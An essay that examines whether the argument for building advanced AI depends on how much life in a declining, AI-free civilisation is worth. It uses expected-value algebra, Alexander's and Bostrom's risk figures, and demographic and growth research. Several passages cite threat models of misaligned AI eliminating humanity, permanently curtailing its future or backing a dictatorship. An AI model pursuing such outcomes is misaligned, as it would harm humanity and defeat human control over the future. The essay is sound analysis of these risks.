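# Does the case for building advanced AI depend on what life in a declining civilisation is worth?

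## Where does the question come from, and what is being compared?

Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and so could change the course of civilisation. People who want to build it usually cite possible benefits such as cures and wealth. Some also expect a civilisation that never builds it to die out or decay, and infer that a considerable risk from AI is worth taking. That inference depends on how a future with advanced AI compares with one without it, and a decaying society still has people living in it. How good their lives would be, and how much those lives should count, are questions for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live.

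Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the argument in one paragraph of *Pause For Thought* (October 2023). The post summarised the *AI Pause Debate* (2023) and added his own thoughts. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, had held the debate a month earlier on whether to pause or slow AI development. Alexander wrote that if we never get AI, he expects the future to be "short and grim". He thinks we will most likely kill ourselves with synthetic biology, such as an engineered plague. If we don't, he expects slower problems to impoverish the world and rot its institutions: technological and economic stagnation, rising totalitarianism and mob rule, falling fertility, and "dysgenics", a supposed worsening of inherited abilities over the generations. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about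 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at 50% or more.

Alexander expressly declined to conclude that we should build AI because 20% is less than 50%. He thinks the slow troubles would take a few generations to reach crisis level, and he normally expects some new technology to change the whole situation well before then. His 50% therefore applies to a world that never gets AI, and a delay of a few years would carry only part of that risk. He also thought that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds of AI going well.

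Suppose, for illustration, that a 50% risk is spread evenly over a century, so five years of it come to about 3.4 percentage points. A five-year pause that cut the AI risk from 20% to 15% would then be worthwhile, even for someone who thought ending up like Venezuela was as bad as dying. Alexander ended up willing to try either a "Regulatory Pause", which lasts until governments can vet new models, or a "Surgical Pause", a short halt just before AI becomes dangerous.

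Alexander still worried that regulators might slow progress so much that civilisation lost its ability to advance technologically before AI arrived. Most people in the debate assumed that any pause would be temporary, and a forecasting tool he consulted put the singularity (the point at which AI transforms everything) at 2040, or no later than 2070 under drastic limits on computing power. But Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, also thought an indefinite pause somewhat plausible, and substantially worse than a brief one. Alexander's 50% is the relevant figure only if the absence of AI is lasting.

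Alexander's paragraph alarmed Ben Millwood, a contributor to the same forum. In November 2024, in *Ben Millwood's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he opened in 2019, he suggested that some people who build AI despite believing it could be catastrophic may do so because they think civilisation would probably collapse without it. If so, he thought, the disagreement could easily go unnoticed, since people hold such a belief as a background assumption and seldom discuss it. Eight days later he quoted Alexander's paragraph as a large part of what had led him to this suspicion, and called it "wildly more pessimistic" than his own default view. In July he had written that he thought the risk from sources other than AI was pretty low. He didn't claim to have refuted Alexander, but said it would be really important to know whether the claim was true, and hoped people would look into it.

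Millwood wanted a probability checked, and it does need checking. But even if we knew it was exactly 50%, we wouldn't know how bad a future without AI would be.

### One percentage for two outcomes

Alexander's figure covers two very different outcomes, "dead or careening towards Venezuela", and he doesn't say how it divides between them. If everyone is dead, nobody is left to have a good or a bad life. Venezuela has been through a terrible economic crisis, but tens of millions of people live there, and they still fall in love, raise children and go to work. A world that went the same way would contain a great many such people, perhaps for a long time.

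With the same headline figures of 20% and 50%, the comparison depends heavily on how the 50% is divided between extinction and Venezuela. Suppose the second figure is exactly 50%, with 40 percentage points for extinction and 10 for Venezuela. Then a world without AI is twice as likely to end in everyone's death as Alexander thinks a world with AI is. If extinction gets 10 points and Venezuela 40, a world with AI is twice as likely to end in everyone's death as one without it. Anyone who still wants to build AI then has to argue either that living in a worldwide Venezuela is very bad or that a future with AI would be very good.

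His wording doesn't settle how to divide the 50 points. He says we "most likely" kill ourselves with synthetic biology, which suggests that perhaps more than half of the points are for extinction, roughly as in the first case. But he also speaks of "bioweapon catastrophe", which could include a plague that killed most people and spared some. "Careening towards" also leaves the endpoint open, since a country can get much poorer for twenty years and then recover. The paragraph is a vivid statement of a worry, and it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out model, but it can't support a comparison of values until someone separates the outcomes.

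### Expected value and two different zeros

The standard tool for comparing risky options is *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An option with a 20% chance of an outcome worth 0 and an 80% chance of an outcome worth 100 has an expected value of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80. Every outcome needs both a probability and a value. Alexander supplied probabilities. Someone who compares his 20% directly with his 50% is in effect assigning the same value to every outcome those percentages cover.

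Assigning values to outcomes requires a scale with a zero point. It is convenient to put *extinction* at 0, where extinction means the death of all humans with no successor of moral worth. Humans might instead die out and leave behind other beings whose lives matter, such as conscious machines, and that future would need a value of its own. The choice of zero does not by itself change how the options rank, because adding 1,000 to the value of every outcome raises the expected value of every option by 1,000.

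If extinction has a value of 0, giving decline a value of 0 as well implies that a society of living people, whatever their joys and miseries, is worth exactly as much as an empty planet. That is a substantial moral claim. It may be defensible, but it is easy to make by accident by treating both outcomes as "doom".

Another zero applies to a single life. The *neutral level* is the level of lifetime welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Philosophers call a life above that level a life worth living. Because the neutral level concerns welfare over a whole lifetime, it isn't simply the point at which people would rather die. A good life can end with an awful year, and a person can want to carry on with a life that is bad for them overall, say for the sake of their children.

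Suppose the neutral level is 0, a typical life today scores 10, and a typical life in a declining society scores 6. A typical person in the declining society is then 4 points worse off than one today, but their life is still worth 6 points compared with an empty world. Words like "grim" and "decaying" encourage a comparison with today, but weighing decline against extinction requires a comparison with an empty world. If the typical score in a declining society were −2, each life would be bad for the person living it, and the society could well be worse than an empty world.

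Philosophers disagree about how the value of individual lives determines the value of a whole future. On the *total view*, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. A declining society whose lives average 6 therefore has positive value, and more such lives would increase it. On rival theories, added lives must meet a stricter standard to make an outcome better, or bringing extra people into existence does not make it better at all.

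### Extinction, collapse, decline and stagnation

People use these words loosely, and often interchangeably. They differ in how fast things get worse and in who is still around afterwards.

| Outcome | What happens | Who lives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All humans die and leave no successor of moral worth | Nobody |
| Collapse | Most of the population, or industrial society itself, disappears quickly | Survivors, who may or may not rebuild |
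| Decline | Population, wealth, knowledge or the quality of institutions falls over a long period | Successive generations, perhaps smaller or poorer ones |
| Stagnation | Growth and new technology stop for a long period, while living standards hold roughly steady | People who live about as well as their grandparents did |

All four appear in Alexander's paragraph. Synthetic biology could bring extinction or collapse. His "fertility collapse" is a form of decline, despite the name, because low birth rates shrink a population over generations. Decaying institutions are also a form of decline. He lists stagnation among the things that will impoverish the world, but a society can stop growing without getting poorer, so he would need some further mechanism to get from stagnation to the "Venezuela" part of his forecast.

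One category can also lead to another. A long decline might end in collapse or extinction, or it might reverse, and survivors of a collapse might rebuild within a few centuries. Anyone who assigns a value to decline is therefore valuing a whole stretch of history, including how it ends.

The forum essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* states its comparison more explicitly than Alexander does. Its author writes for longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks today. In one scenario, misaligned AI (AI with goals that its makers did not intend) destroys humanity this century, and the value of the future is 0. In the other, nobody builds advanced AI, and humanity lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, with welfare at about its twenty-first-century level, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ends it. The author supposes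 that this second future realises a billionth of the value that was possible, and concludes that the loss is roughly as large as the loss from extinction.

Here, at least, the two outcomes have separate values, so a reader can see how the author compares them. That billionth would include about ten trillion lives over the 100,000 years if the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for eighty years on average (the essay gives neither figure). The author grants that the gap between this future and extinction is vast in absolute terms. It looks small only next to the far larger future that the author thinks AI could make possible.

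The essay also uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The author counts indefinite stagnation as one. Grouping stagnation with extinction is sensible for some purposes, since something enormous is permanently lost in both cases. But the definition groups outcomes by what humanity fails to achieve, and two outcomes in the same group can differ by ten trillion lives.

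### Where the value of decline enters

If people build advanced AI, there is a probability *p* of an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills humanity or permanently takes its future away. Otherwise AI goes well, and the future is worth *G*. If people don't build it, there is a probability *e* of extinction and a probability *d* of decline, which is worth *D*. Otherwise civilisation goes on well without advanced AI, and the future is worth *F*. Extinction and an AI catastrophe both count as 0. A fuller account would give collapse and stagnation their own values. Counting an AI catastrophe as 0 is also a simplification, because people could go on living after losing control of their future, and their lives would raise the same question as lives in decline.

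*D*, the value of life in a declining society, appears only on the side without AI. Learning more about it would change how AI compares with the alternative, but would not make AI safer or a good future with AI any better. Suppose *p* is 20% and *G* is 100, so that building AI has an expected value of 80. Suppose also that without AI there is a 25% chance of extinction, a 25% chance of decline and a 50% chance of a good future worth 60. Not building AI then has an expected value of 30 if decline is worth 0, and 40 if decline is worth 40. The value of building AI stays at 80, so its lead shrinks from 50 to 40. Building AI is better in both cases with these invented numbers, but with some others the value of decline would determine which option is better.

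The two sides of the comparison are cleanly separate only if a world with advanced AI doesn't decline as well. The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) expects smart machines to rise while the human population declines. If he is right, some of the decline will happen with or without advanced AI, and only the difference that AI makes to it should count in AI's favour.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, raised a harder case in an email to Alexander, which he printed in the notes to *Pause For Thought*. She wanted him to consider that alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend, might never succeed, especially since he seemed to think that civilisation would decline without AI. If alignment never succeeds and civilisation would decline without AI, then *p* is close to 1, and there is little chance of a good future with AI and none without it. The choice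 is then between an AI catastrophe, valued at 0, and a declining society full of people, valued at *D*.

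## When does the value of decline change which option is better?

In Elmore's case, not building AI is better as long as life in decline is worth anything. Most people think both options have some chance of turning out well. For them, *D* has to exceed 0 by some margin before it favours not building, and a short calculation shows how large that margin is. Neither Elmore nor Alexander did this calculation, though most of the probabilities in it are Alexander's. The values are only illustrative.

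### The break-even value

With extinction and an AI catastrophe both worth 0, only the other outcomes add to an option's expected value. Building AI has one such outcome, a good future worth *G*:

Building AI = (1 − p)G

Not building it has two, decline (worth *D*) and a good future without AI (worth *F*):

Not building AI = dD + (1 − e − d)F

The options are equally good when these two expressions are equal. Subtracting (1 − e − d)F from both and dividing by *d* gives the *break-even value* of decline, written D*:

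D* = [(1 − p)G − (1 − e − d)F] / d

Building AI has the higher expected value if and only if decline is worth less than D*. The part in square brackets is how much higher its expected value would be if decline were worth nothing. When decline is unlikely, it has to be very valuable to make up that difference, so a small *d* gives a large D*.

By the same algebra, building AI is better by d(D* − D), so an error in *D* matters more when decline is more likely. Misjudging *D* by 0.5 changes the comparison by only 0.05 if decline has a 10% chance, but by 0.25 if it has a 50% chance.

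*D* is the value of a whole future, not the quality of a typical life in it. Suppose people in a declining society live 60% as well as people in a flourishing one. On the total view, the declining society is worth 60% as much as the flourishing one only if it has the same number of people. With half as many people, it is worth 30% as much.

### Alexander's numbers

Alexander's 20% gives *p* = 0.2, and his 50% gives *e* + *d* = 0.5. He didn't give the values. The simplest assumption is that a future that goes well is equally good with or without AI, so *G* and *F* are both 1. Few people who want to build AI would accept this, but it shows the effect of the probabilities alone.

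Building AI is then worth 0.8. Not building it is worth 0.5 plus whatever decline contributes. If decline is worth 0, building is better, at 0.8 compared with 0.5.

If all 50 points are for decline and none for extinction, the break-even value D* is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Someone who thinks a declining world is worth 0.7 of a flourishing one should prefer not to build AI, because not building is worth 0.85 and building is worth 0.8. If 40 points are for decline and 10 for extinction, D* rises to 0.75. If the points divide equally, D* is 1.2. Decline is by definition no better than flourishing, which is worth 1, so in that case the value of decline can't change the ranking.

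No way of dividing the 50 points brings D* below 0.6. Alexander also wrote "50%+", and a higher total would strengthen the case for AI. If decline had a 60% chance and extinction none, D* would be about 0.67. So on these assumptions, decline has to be worth at least three-fifths of a good future before it can count decisively against building AI. That requirement is demanding but not absurd. A declining civilisation would exactly meet it if it had as many lives as a flourishing one and each scored 6 instead of 10.

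### Extinction without AI against catastrophe with it

Under the equal split, the break-even value was above 1 because extinction without AI (25%) was more likely than catastrophe with AI (20%). More generally, when *G* and *F* are equal, a *D* below the value of a good future can make not building AI the better option only if *e* is smaller than *p*.

To see why, suppose decline were exactly as good as flourishing, so that *D*, *F* and *G* are all 1. Then the only bad outcomes are the ones worth 0. Not building AI is worth 1 − *e*, and building it is worth 1 − *p*. If *e* is at least as large as *p*, not building is no better than building even here. Any lower value of *D* makes it worse still, so it can never come out ahead. If *e* is smaller than *p*, not building is strictly better when *D* is 1, and it remains better for values of *D* a little below 1. With *G* and *F* both at 1, the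 formula reduces to:

D* = 1 − (p − e) / d

This is below 1 exactly when *e* is below *p*, and above 0 exactly when *p* is below *e* + *d*. So if decline is worth more than an empty world but less than a flourishing one, its exact value determines which option is better only when the AI risk lies between the chance of extinction without AI and the combined chance of extinction and decline. With Alexander's numbers, that means extinction must account for fewer than 20 of the 50 points.

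If Alexander's remark that synthetic biology will "most likely" finish us means that extinction gets more than half of the points, *e* is above 0.25 and D* is above 1.2. Someone who thought life in a worldwide Venezuela would be almost as good as flourishing would still have to prefer building AI, because everyone is more likely to die without it. On this reading, the objection that he neglected the people living in a declining society is correct but doesn't change his conclusion.

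But he doesn't specify how the 50% divides between extinction and decline. His "most likely" has no time limit, whereas the 50% covers the next 100 years, and some plagues might leave survivors. Suppose engineered plagues account for 35 of the 50 percentage points and slow decline for 15, and suppose half of the plagues spare enough people for humanity to carry on in a poorer world. The probability of extinction is then 17.5%, which is less than the 20% risk from AI. If the survivors' future is worth as much as slow decline, the two together have a probability of 32.5%, and D* is about 0.92. The value of decline can then change which option is better, but only if decline is nearly as good as flourishing. Whether a plague could kill the last few million people is a factual question about pathogens and isolated populations, and someone who accepts Alexander's other figures needs to answer it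 before any question about welfare.

### If a future with AI is better than one without it

Most people who want to build AI expect it to make a good future better. If *G* is 1.2 and *F* stays at 1, building AI is worth 0.96 on Alexander's figures. If all 50 points go to decline, which is the split least favourable to AI, D* rises from 0.6 to 0.92. If *G* is 2, D* is 2.2, so a declining society would have to be more than twice as good as a flourishing one for not building AI to be the better option.

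The condition for *D* to matter is now stricter. Decline worth less than *F* can favour not building only if (1 − p)G is smaller than (1 − e)F. With a 20% AI risk and no chance of extinction otherwise, *G* has to be below 1.25. So someone who accepts Alexander's 20% and 50% and thinks advanced AI would make a good future at least 25% better can rank the two options without an opinion about life in decline. Some people give *G* far higher values. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* is an extreme case, putting a future without AI at a billionth of the possible value.

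*G* could also be smaller than *F*. Someone might think that even a well-behaved AI would leave people dependent and with little to do, and so put *G* at 0.8. Building AI is then worth 0.64, and with all 50 points on decline, D* drops to 0.28.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts with a similar choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) immediately and never launching it. Bostrom calculates the acceptable risk instead of the value of the alternative, and he considers only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below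 about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to roughly the 40 years they would otherwise have.

In the terms used here, Bostrom's good future with AI is worth 35 times his future without it. His formula also includes weights for the quality of life before and after superintelligence, so we can use it to test what happens if life without AI gets worse. Halving the quality of life without AI raises the acceptable risk only slightly, from about 97% to about 98.6%. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, for a total of 60. The acceptable risk is then about 33%, and halving the quality of life without AI doubles it to about 67%. The quality of life without AI therefore affects the comparison much more when AI offers a modest gain than when it offers an enormous one.

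### A higher AI risk, and catastrophes with survivors

The 20% has so far covered every kind of AI catastrophe, but Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, separates extinction from other permanent losses. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the current amount of safety work, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he thinks there is a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might strike before superintelligence is reached.

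Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so the two risks add up to 44%. Both kinds of outcome count as AI catastrophes here. With *p* at 0.44 and *G* and *F* at 1, building AI is worth 0.56, only slightly more than the 0.5 that not building is worth when decline counts for nothing. The break-even value falls to 0.12 if all 50 points are for decline. (The 50% dates from 2023 and the 44% from 2026, so Alexander may never have held both opinions at the same time.)

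The table gives D* for several combinations, with *F* set to 1 and the value of an AI catastrophe set to 0. Where D* is above 1, building is the better option for every kind of decline.

| Chances without AI | *p* = 0.2, *G* = 1 | *p* = 0.2, *G* = 1.2 | *p* = 0.2, *G* = 2 | *p* = 0.44, *G* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% decline, no extinction | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.20 | 0.12 |
| 40% decline, 10% extinction | 0.75 | 1.15 | 2.75 | 0.15 |
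| 25% decline, 25% extinction | 1.20 | 1.84 | 4.40 | 0.24 |

The right-hand column's strong support for not building AI depends on counting all 44 points as worth nothing. On that assumption, a declining society would need only an eighth to a quarter of the value of a flourishing one for not building AI to be the better option. But people could still be alive in many of the futures that make up the extra 24 points. Alexander himself thinks that even if someone used AI to seize power, "things probably go fine" in most cases, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty has little reason to be cruel. It would be inconsistent to value lives in a declining society but not lives under an AI-backed dictator.

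Suppose the 24 points of curtailed futures are worth 0.5 on average. Building AI is then worth 0.68, and with all 50 points on decline, the break-even value D* rises from 0.12 to 0.36. If a curtailed future is instead worth exactly as much as decline, the two options are equal when 0.56 + 0.24D = 0.5 + 0.5D, so D* is about 0.23. The condition on extinction also changes. If people survive in all the curtailed futures, decline can favour not building only when extinction is less likely without AI than with it, so the relevant AI risk goes back to 20%. An equal split of the 50 points, which gave a break-even value of 0.24 in the table, then gives one far above 1.

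More generally, if an AI catastrophe has a value *C* instead of 0, the expected value of building AI rises by *pC* and D* rises by *pC* / *d*. *C* could be positive even if every human died. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, counts a trillion future human lives as lost if AI goes wrong. A commenter replied that the AIs that replaced humanity might have some value, and that a universe full of them could then be worth a lot. The poster thought such an outcome very bad, but agreed that anyone who valued it highly could use the same calculation to argue for rushing.

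*C* could also be negative. The post mentions that superintelligence might create suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be worse than an empty universe. With Alexander's original 20% and all 50 points on decline, a *C* of 0.5 raises D* from 0.6 to 0.8, while a *C* of −1.5 lowers it to 0, so that not building is better whenever life in decline is good on balance.

### If decline is worse than an empty world

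Someone who thinks most lives in a declining society would be bad for the people living them might put *D* below 0. With Alexander's original figures, this increases the advantage of building AI. If *D* is −0.2 and all 50 percentage points are for decline, not building AI is worth 0.4, and building it is still worth 0.8.

Giving decline a negative value can change the ranking for people who are more worried about AI. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity if companies do only as much safety work as normal corporate incentives encourage. If the further 30% risk stays the same, *p* is 0.65 and building AI is worth 0.35. Not building is then better even if decline is worth nothing, and D* is −0.3. Only someone who thought decline considerably worse than extinction would still have a reason to build AI.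 They would also have to accept that, without AI, a world that ends quickly in a plague is better than one that slowly decays.

People who are unsure what decline is worth can use a probability-weighted average, since the formula needs only the expected value of *D*. This average can differ from the value they think most likely. Suppose there is a three-quarters chance that decline is worth 0.8 and a one-quarter chance that it is worth −0.4, perhaps because it ends in a brutal tyranny. The average is 0.5. If the break-even value is 0.6, building AI is better, even though decline is probably worth more than that. A fairly small chance of a terrible decline can therefore matter more than the exact value of an ordinary one.

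### Two options, one date and separate risks

The model allows only two options, but a government or a company has others, such as spending money on defences against engineered plagues. With the equal split, *G* and *F* at 1 and a 20% AI risk, the break-even value D* was 1.2. Suppose such defences cut the risk of extinction without AI from 25% to 5%, and civilisation went on well in the 20% of cases where they prevented extinction. D* would then fall to 0.4, so the value of decline would matter to the choice.

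The model also assumes that people choose once and for all. After his first calculation, Bostrom instead lets the launch date vary, so that waiting makes AI safer while people go on dying of other causes. If people wait, decline could also do harm in a second way, by leaving civilisation unable to build AI later.

*Pausing AI is positive expected value* leaves this out. The post gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going right if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if people delay it until 2100. Waiting wins because a good outcome is worth almost the same at either date. A commenter objected that this ignores the possibility of civilisation permanently collapsing without AI. The author expected the world to keep improving until 2100, and doubted that a different assumption would affect the conclusion. But the conclusion would change if the chance of losing the ability to build AI before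 2100 were above two in seven, or about 29%, because waiting would then have less than a 50% chance of leading to a good outcome. That threshold is well below the 50% chance Alexander gave for death or decline within a century, although not every decline would prevent people from building AI.

Finally, the model treats *p* and *d* as separate numbers, but they may have common causes. Corrupt and incompetent institutions could cause decline and also handle AI badly. For example, institutions might be equally likely to be good or bad, where good ones mean a 5% AI risk and no decline, and bad ones mean a 35% AI risk and certain decline. In either case, there is no chance of extinction without AI. The average AI risk is then 20% and the average chance of decline is 50%, as before. For someone who can't tell which kind of institutions they have, the break-even value is still 0.6, because the calculation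 uses only the averages.

Someone who can tell whether institutions are good or bad faces a different choice in each case. If *G* and *F* are both 1, then with good institutions not building AI is worth 1 and building it is worth 0.95, so the value of decline, *D*, is irrelevant. With bad institutions, building AI is worth 0.65 and not building it is worth *D*.

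## Would civilisation decline without advanced AI, and would the decline last?

Alexander linked to sources for the slower troubles on his list, and a reader of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum went through them. The first link was about progress slowing, which is different from decline. The second was about cost disease, the tendency of services such as teaching and medicine to become more expensive as other industries grow more productive. Cost disease has accompanied 200 years of rapid growth, and another reader pointed out that growth causes it. A post on totalitarianism discussed what "democratic" could mean in principle and gave no reason to think the risk was high or rising. The first reader responded to the concern about mobs that silence dissent by noting that the Soviet Union, and China from the early 1980s, grew while tolerating very little dissent. The last link was to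 Alexander's own writing on fertility and dysgenics, where he mostly argued that both were less threatening than some people believe.

This criticism of the links seems right, since none of them shows that anything will decline. But the reader also relied on the growth record of the past 200 years, when the world's population rose from about one billion to eight billion. Demographers now expect the population to start shrinking this century, and a better case for decline than Alexander's starts with that forecast.

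### Falling fertility

To replace itself, a population needs slightly more than two children per woman, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few girls die before adulthood. The world average fell from 2.6 in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), a press release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The world's population is still growing because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children.

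dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the UN's central forecast has the world population rising from 8.3 billion to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Under the UN's low-birth scenario, it peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie didn't expect the UN revision due in July 2026 to forecast numbers that low, but noted that China already had 9.6 million fewer people than the UN had projected in 2024.

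Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University expect something close to the low scenario. A Russian news report, APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, summarises their study of 236 countries. They think world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026, and that on present trends the population will peak at about 9 billion by 2056.

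In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) extend population projections to see what would happen in the centuries after a peak this century. They follow the UN's medium projection until 2100, then assume every country moves over a few decades to the same fixed fertility rate and stays there. Their model tracks each year's newborns as they age, have children and die.

In their main example, the fertility rate stays at 1.66 births per woman, the American figure for 2020, which makes each generation about a fifth smaller than the last. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Yearly births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. The table gives their results for other rates.

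| Long-run births per woman | Region with a similar rate | Share of all human births already past | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2235 | 2270 |

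The differences between the rows matter a good deal for whether a decline would last. A world that settles at a fertility rate of 1.8 has about 250 more years before births fall below 20 million than one that settles at 1.2, which gives habits, technology or the mix of cultures more time in which they could change. Geruso and Spears think the differences hardly matter, because in every row only 20 or 30 billion lives are still to come. That is fair if the question is how many people will ever live.

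With 20 million births a year and lives of 85 years, the world of 2350 would still have at least 1.7 billion people, and probably more than 2 billion, since the older generations would be larger. Geruso and Spears doubt that the population would keep shrinking this way until the last couple had one child. They worry that a much smaller humanity would be easier to wipe out.

The main evidence offered that fertility would stay low for so long comes from 27 countries with good statistics where women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children. The average has not risen above 2 again in any of them, even where governments tried to encourage births. The demographers Raftery and Ševčíková also give a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300.

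The record of 27 countries is weaker evidence than it sounds. It starts with women born in 1950, and how many children a woman has in her lifetime is known only once she is past childbearing, so the record covers roughly one generation of mothers. The countries are mostly rich ones going through the same social changes at the same time, so they are not 27 independent tests. The starting date also leaves out most of the mothers of the baby boom, the best-known case of fertility rising after a long fall. In the 1930s, many demographers in rich countries expected populations to start shrinking soon, and they were wrong for decades. Still, the baby boom ended within about twenty years, and fertility then began falling again.

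Geruso and Spears answer doubts about population forecasts by citing the UN's record. In 1990 the UN projected 8.5 billion people for 2025 and missed by only 3.6%. Its 1968 projection for 2000 missed by 4.6%. But totals are easy to forecast over thirty years, because most of the people who will be counted are already alive, and so are most of the parents of those not yet born. Over 300 years, the total depends almost entirely on the choices of people whose grandparents haven't been born. The UN's record is therefore good evidence that the population will peak this century, but much weaker evidence that it will still be falling in 2300.

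### Fewer people to have new ideas

A smaller population isn't necessarily a poorer one. Whether having fewer people would end economic growth depends on where growth comes from. In *The End of Economic Growth*, the economist Jones (2022) works through the standard theory, in which living standards rise because people discover new ideas. Everyone can use an idea once someone has found it, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population adds to that stock faster.

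In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. Suppose knowledge and income per person are growing at 1% a year, and the population shrinks by 1% a year. Growth falls to 0.99% the next year, about 0.98% the year after, and so on towards zero. The growth rates fall fast enough that their sum is finite, so income per person levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level while the population keeps shrinking.

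Jones then allows for ideas getting harder to find:

Growth rate of knowledge = αN^λ / A^β

*N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of knowledge, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if each advance makes the next one harder. When the population is growing, the rise in *N* can offset the rise in *A*, and growth continues. When the population is shrinking, the fall in *N* and the rise in *A* both lower the growth rate.

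If *g* is the present growth rate of income per person and η is the yearly rate at which the population shrinks, income per person eventually reaches this multiple of its present level:

Final income / present income = (1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

Research on how much harder ideas are getting to find suggests that β is about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 0.75. With *g* and η both at 1%, income per person then ends up 1.6 to 1.9 times its current level. If the population shrinks by only 0.5% a year, income per person ends up roughly 1.9 to 2.5 times its current level.

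So in this model nobody gets poorer. People several centuries from now are better off than people today, and there are far fewer of them. In the terms used here that is a decline in population combined with stagnation in living standards, and it looks nothing like Venezuela. (Whether people in a shrinking society would live as well as their incomes suggest is a separate matter.)

Incomes fall in the model only if something else is added, such as the loss of knowledge. Jones notes that if knowledge decays at a constant rate, a shrinking population eventually discovers too little to replace what is lost, and living standards drop. He mentions Tasmania, whose small population lost technology over thousands of years, and Flinders Island, whose people died out. He also thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may preserve it better. A society with two billion people and libraries is very different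 from Tasmania, although manuals don't replace engineers who have run a power station.

Another candidate is scale, since a large market lets people specialise and spreads fixed costs over many customers, as Geruso and Spears point out. The equation above leaves this out, so the final incomes it gives may be too high. But it also treats everyone as a potential source of ideas, when poverty keeps most of the world's talent out of research. The number of researchers could grow for decades while the population shrinks, as more people get an education, though not for ever.

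Jones also asks whether a society could get out of this situation, by letting people in his model choose how many children to have. Parents in this version care about their own family but don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit strangers, and on his figures the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. An imaginary planner who does count those benefits would have the population grow by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%, indefinitely. Jones calls this outcome the "Expanding Cosmos" and uses "Empty Planet" for the one in which living standards level off while the population vanishes.

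He finds that waiting can make the better outcome unreachable. As the population falls, the stock of knowledge per person rises, and each extra person's ideas add less to it. Once the growth of knowledge has slowed to about 0.1% a year, even the planner stops wanting a growing population, and the best available policy also leads to the Empty Planet. With his parameters, a society that starts with knowledge growing at 2% a year reaches this point after about 260 years, when it has about a quarter of its original population.

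That is slow, and people past the threshold would still be physically able to have larger families, but in the model the benefit no longer justifies doing so. A society that wanted more people for some other reason, such as religion, could grow again. A population that only stopped shrinking would still make discoveries, and its living standards would keep rising, though ever more slowly. Jones says his results aren't a forecast, and names three developments that could change them: AI that produces ideas, an end to ageing and death, and selection for groups with many children. By assumption, the first isn't available in a world that never builds advanced AI.

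### Weak selection among cultures

Neither of these accounts explains why people everywhere have started having fewer children. The economist Robin Hanson offered an explanation in an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Hanson had noticed that a shrinking population would stop innovation, and asked why fertility was falling. He found about half a dozen cultural trends, all lowering fertility, and wanted to know why so many would go wrong together.

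He starts from the idea that cultures evolve by natural selection, since people copy successful ways of living and unsuccessful ones die out. Some customs can vary between families or companies, so selection can work at that level. But norms that hold across a whole society, such as those around marriage, can improve only if whole societies compete and some fail.

Hanson thinks this process worked well in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to starvation, and one that adopted a harmful custom would soon lose out to its neighbours. Customs changed very slowly, and so did the conditions they had to adapt to, with the world economy doubling about once every thousand years. Nation-building then merged the peasant cultures into one or two hundred national ones, and in the last century the world's elites have largely merged into a single culture. Wealth,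 health and peace now keep badly adapted cultures alive. The economy doubles in under 20 years, so cultures have to adapt much faster, while youth movements keep changing them for reasons that have little to do with long-run survival. A harmful custom can therefore spread almost everywhere and last a long time before anything corrects it.

He expects something like the fall of Rome, in which population declines first, then the economy, then the rate of innovation. He expects tolerance and openness to decline next, because he thinks societies became liberal largely to keep up with successful liberal rivals, and without innovation that pressure would disappear.

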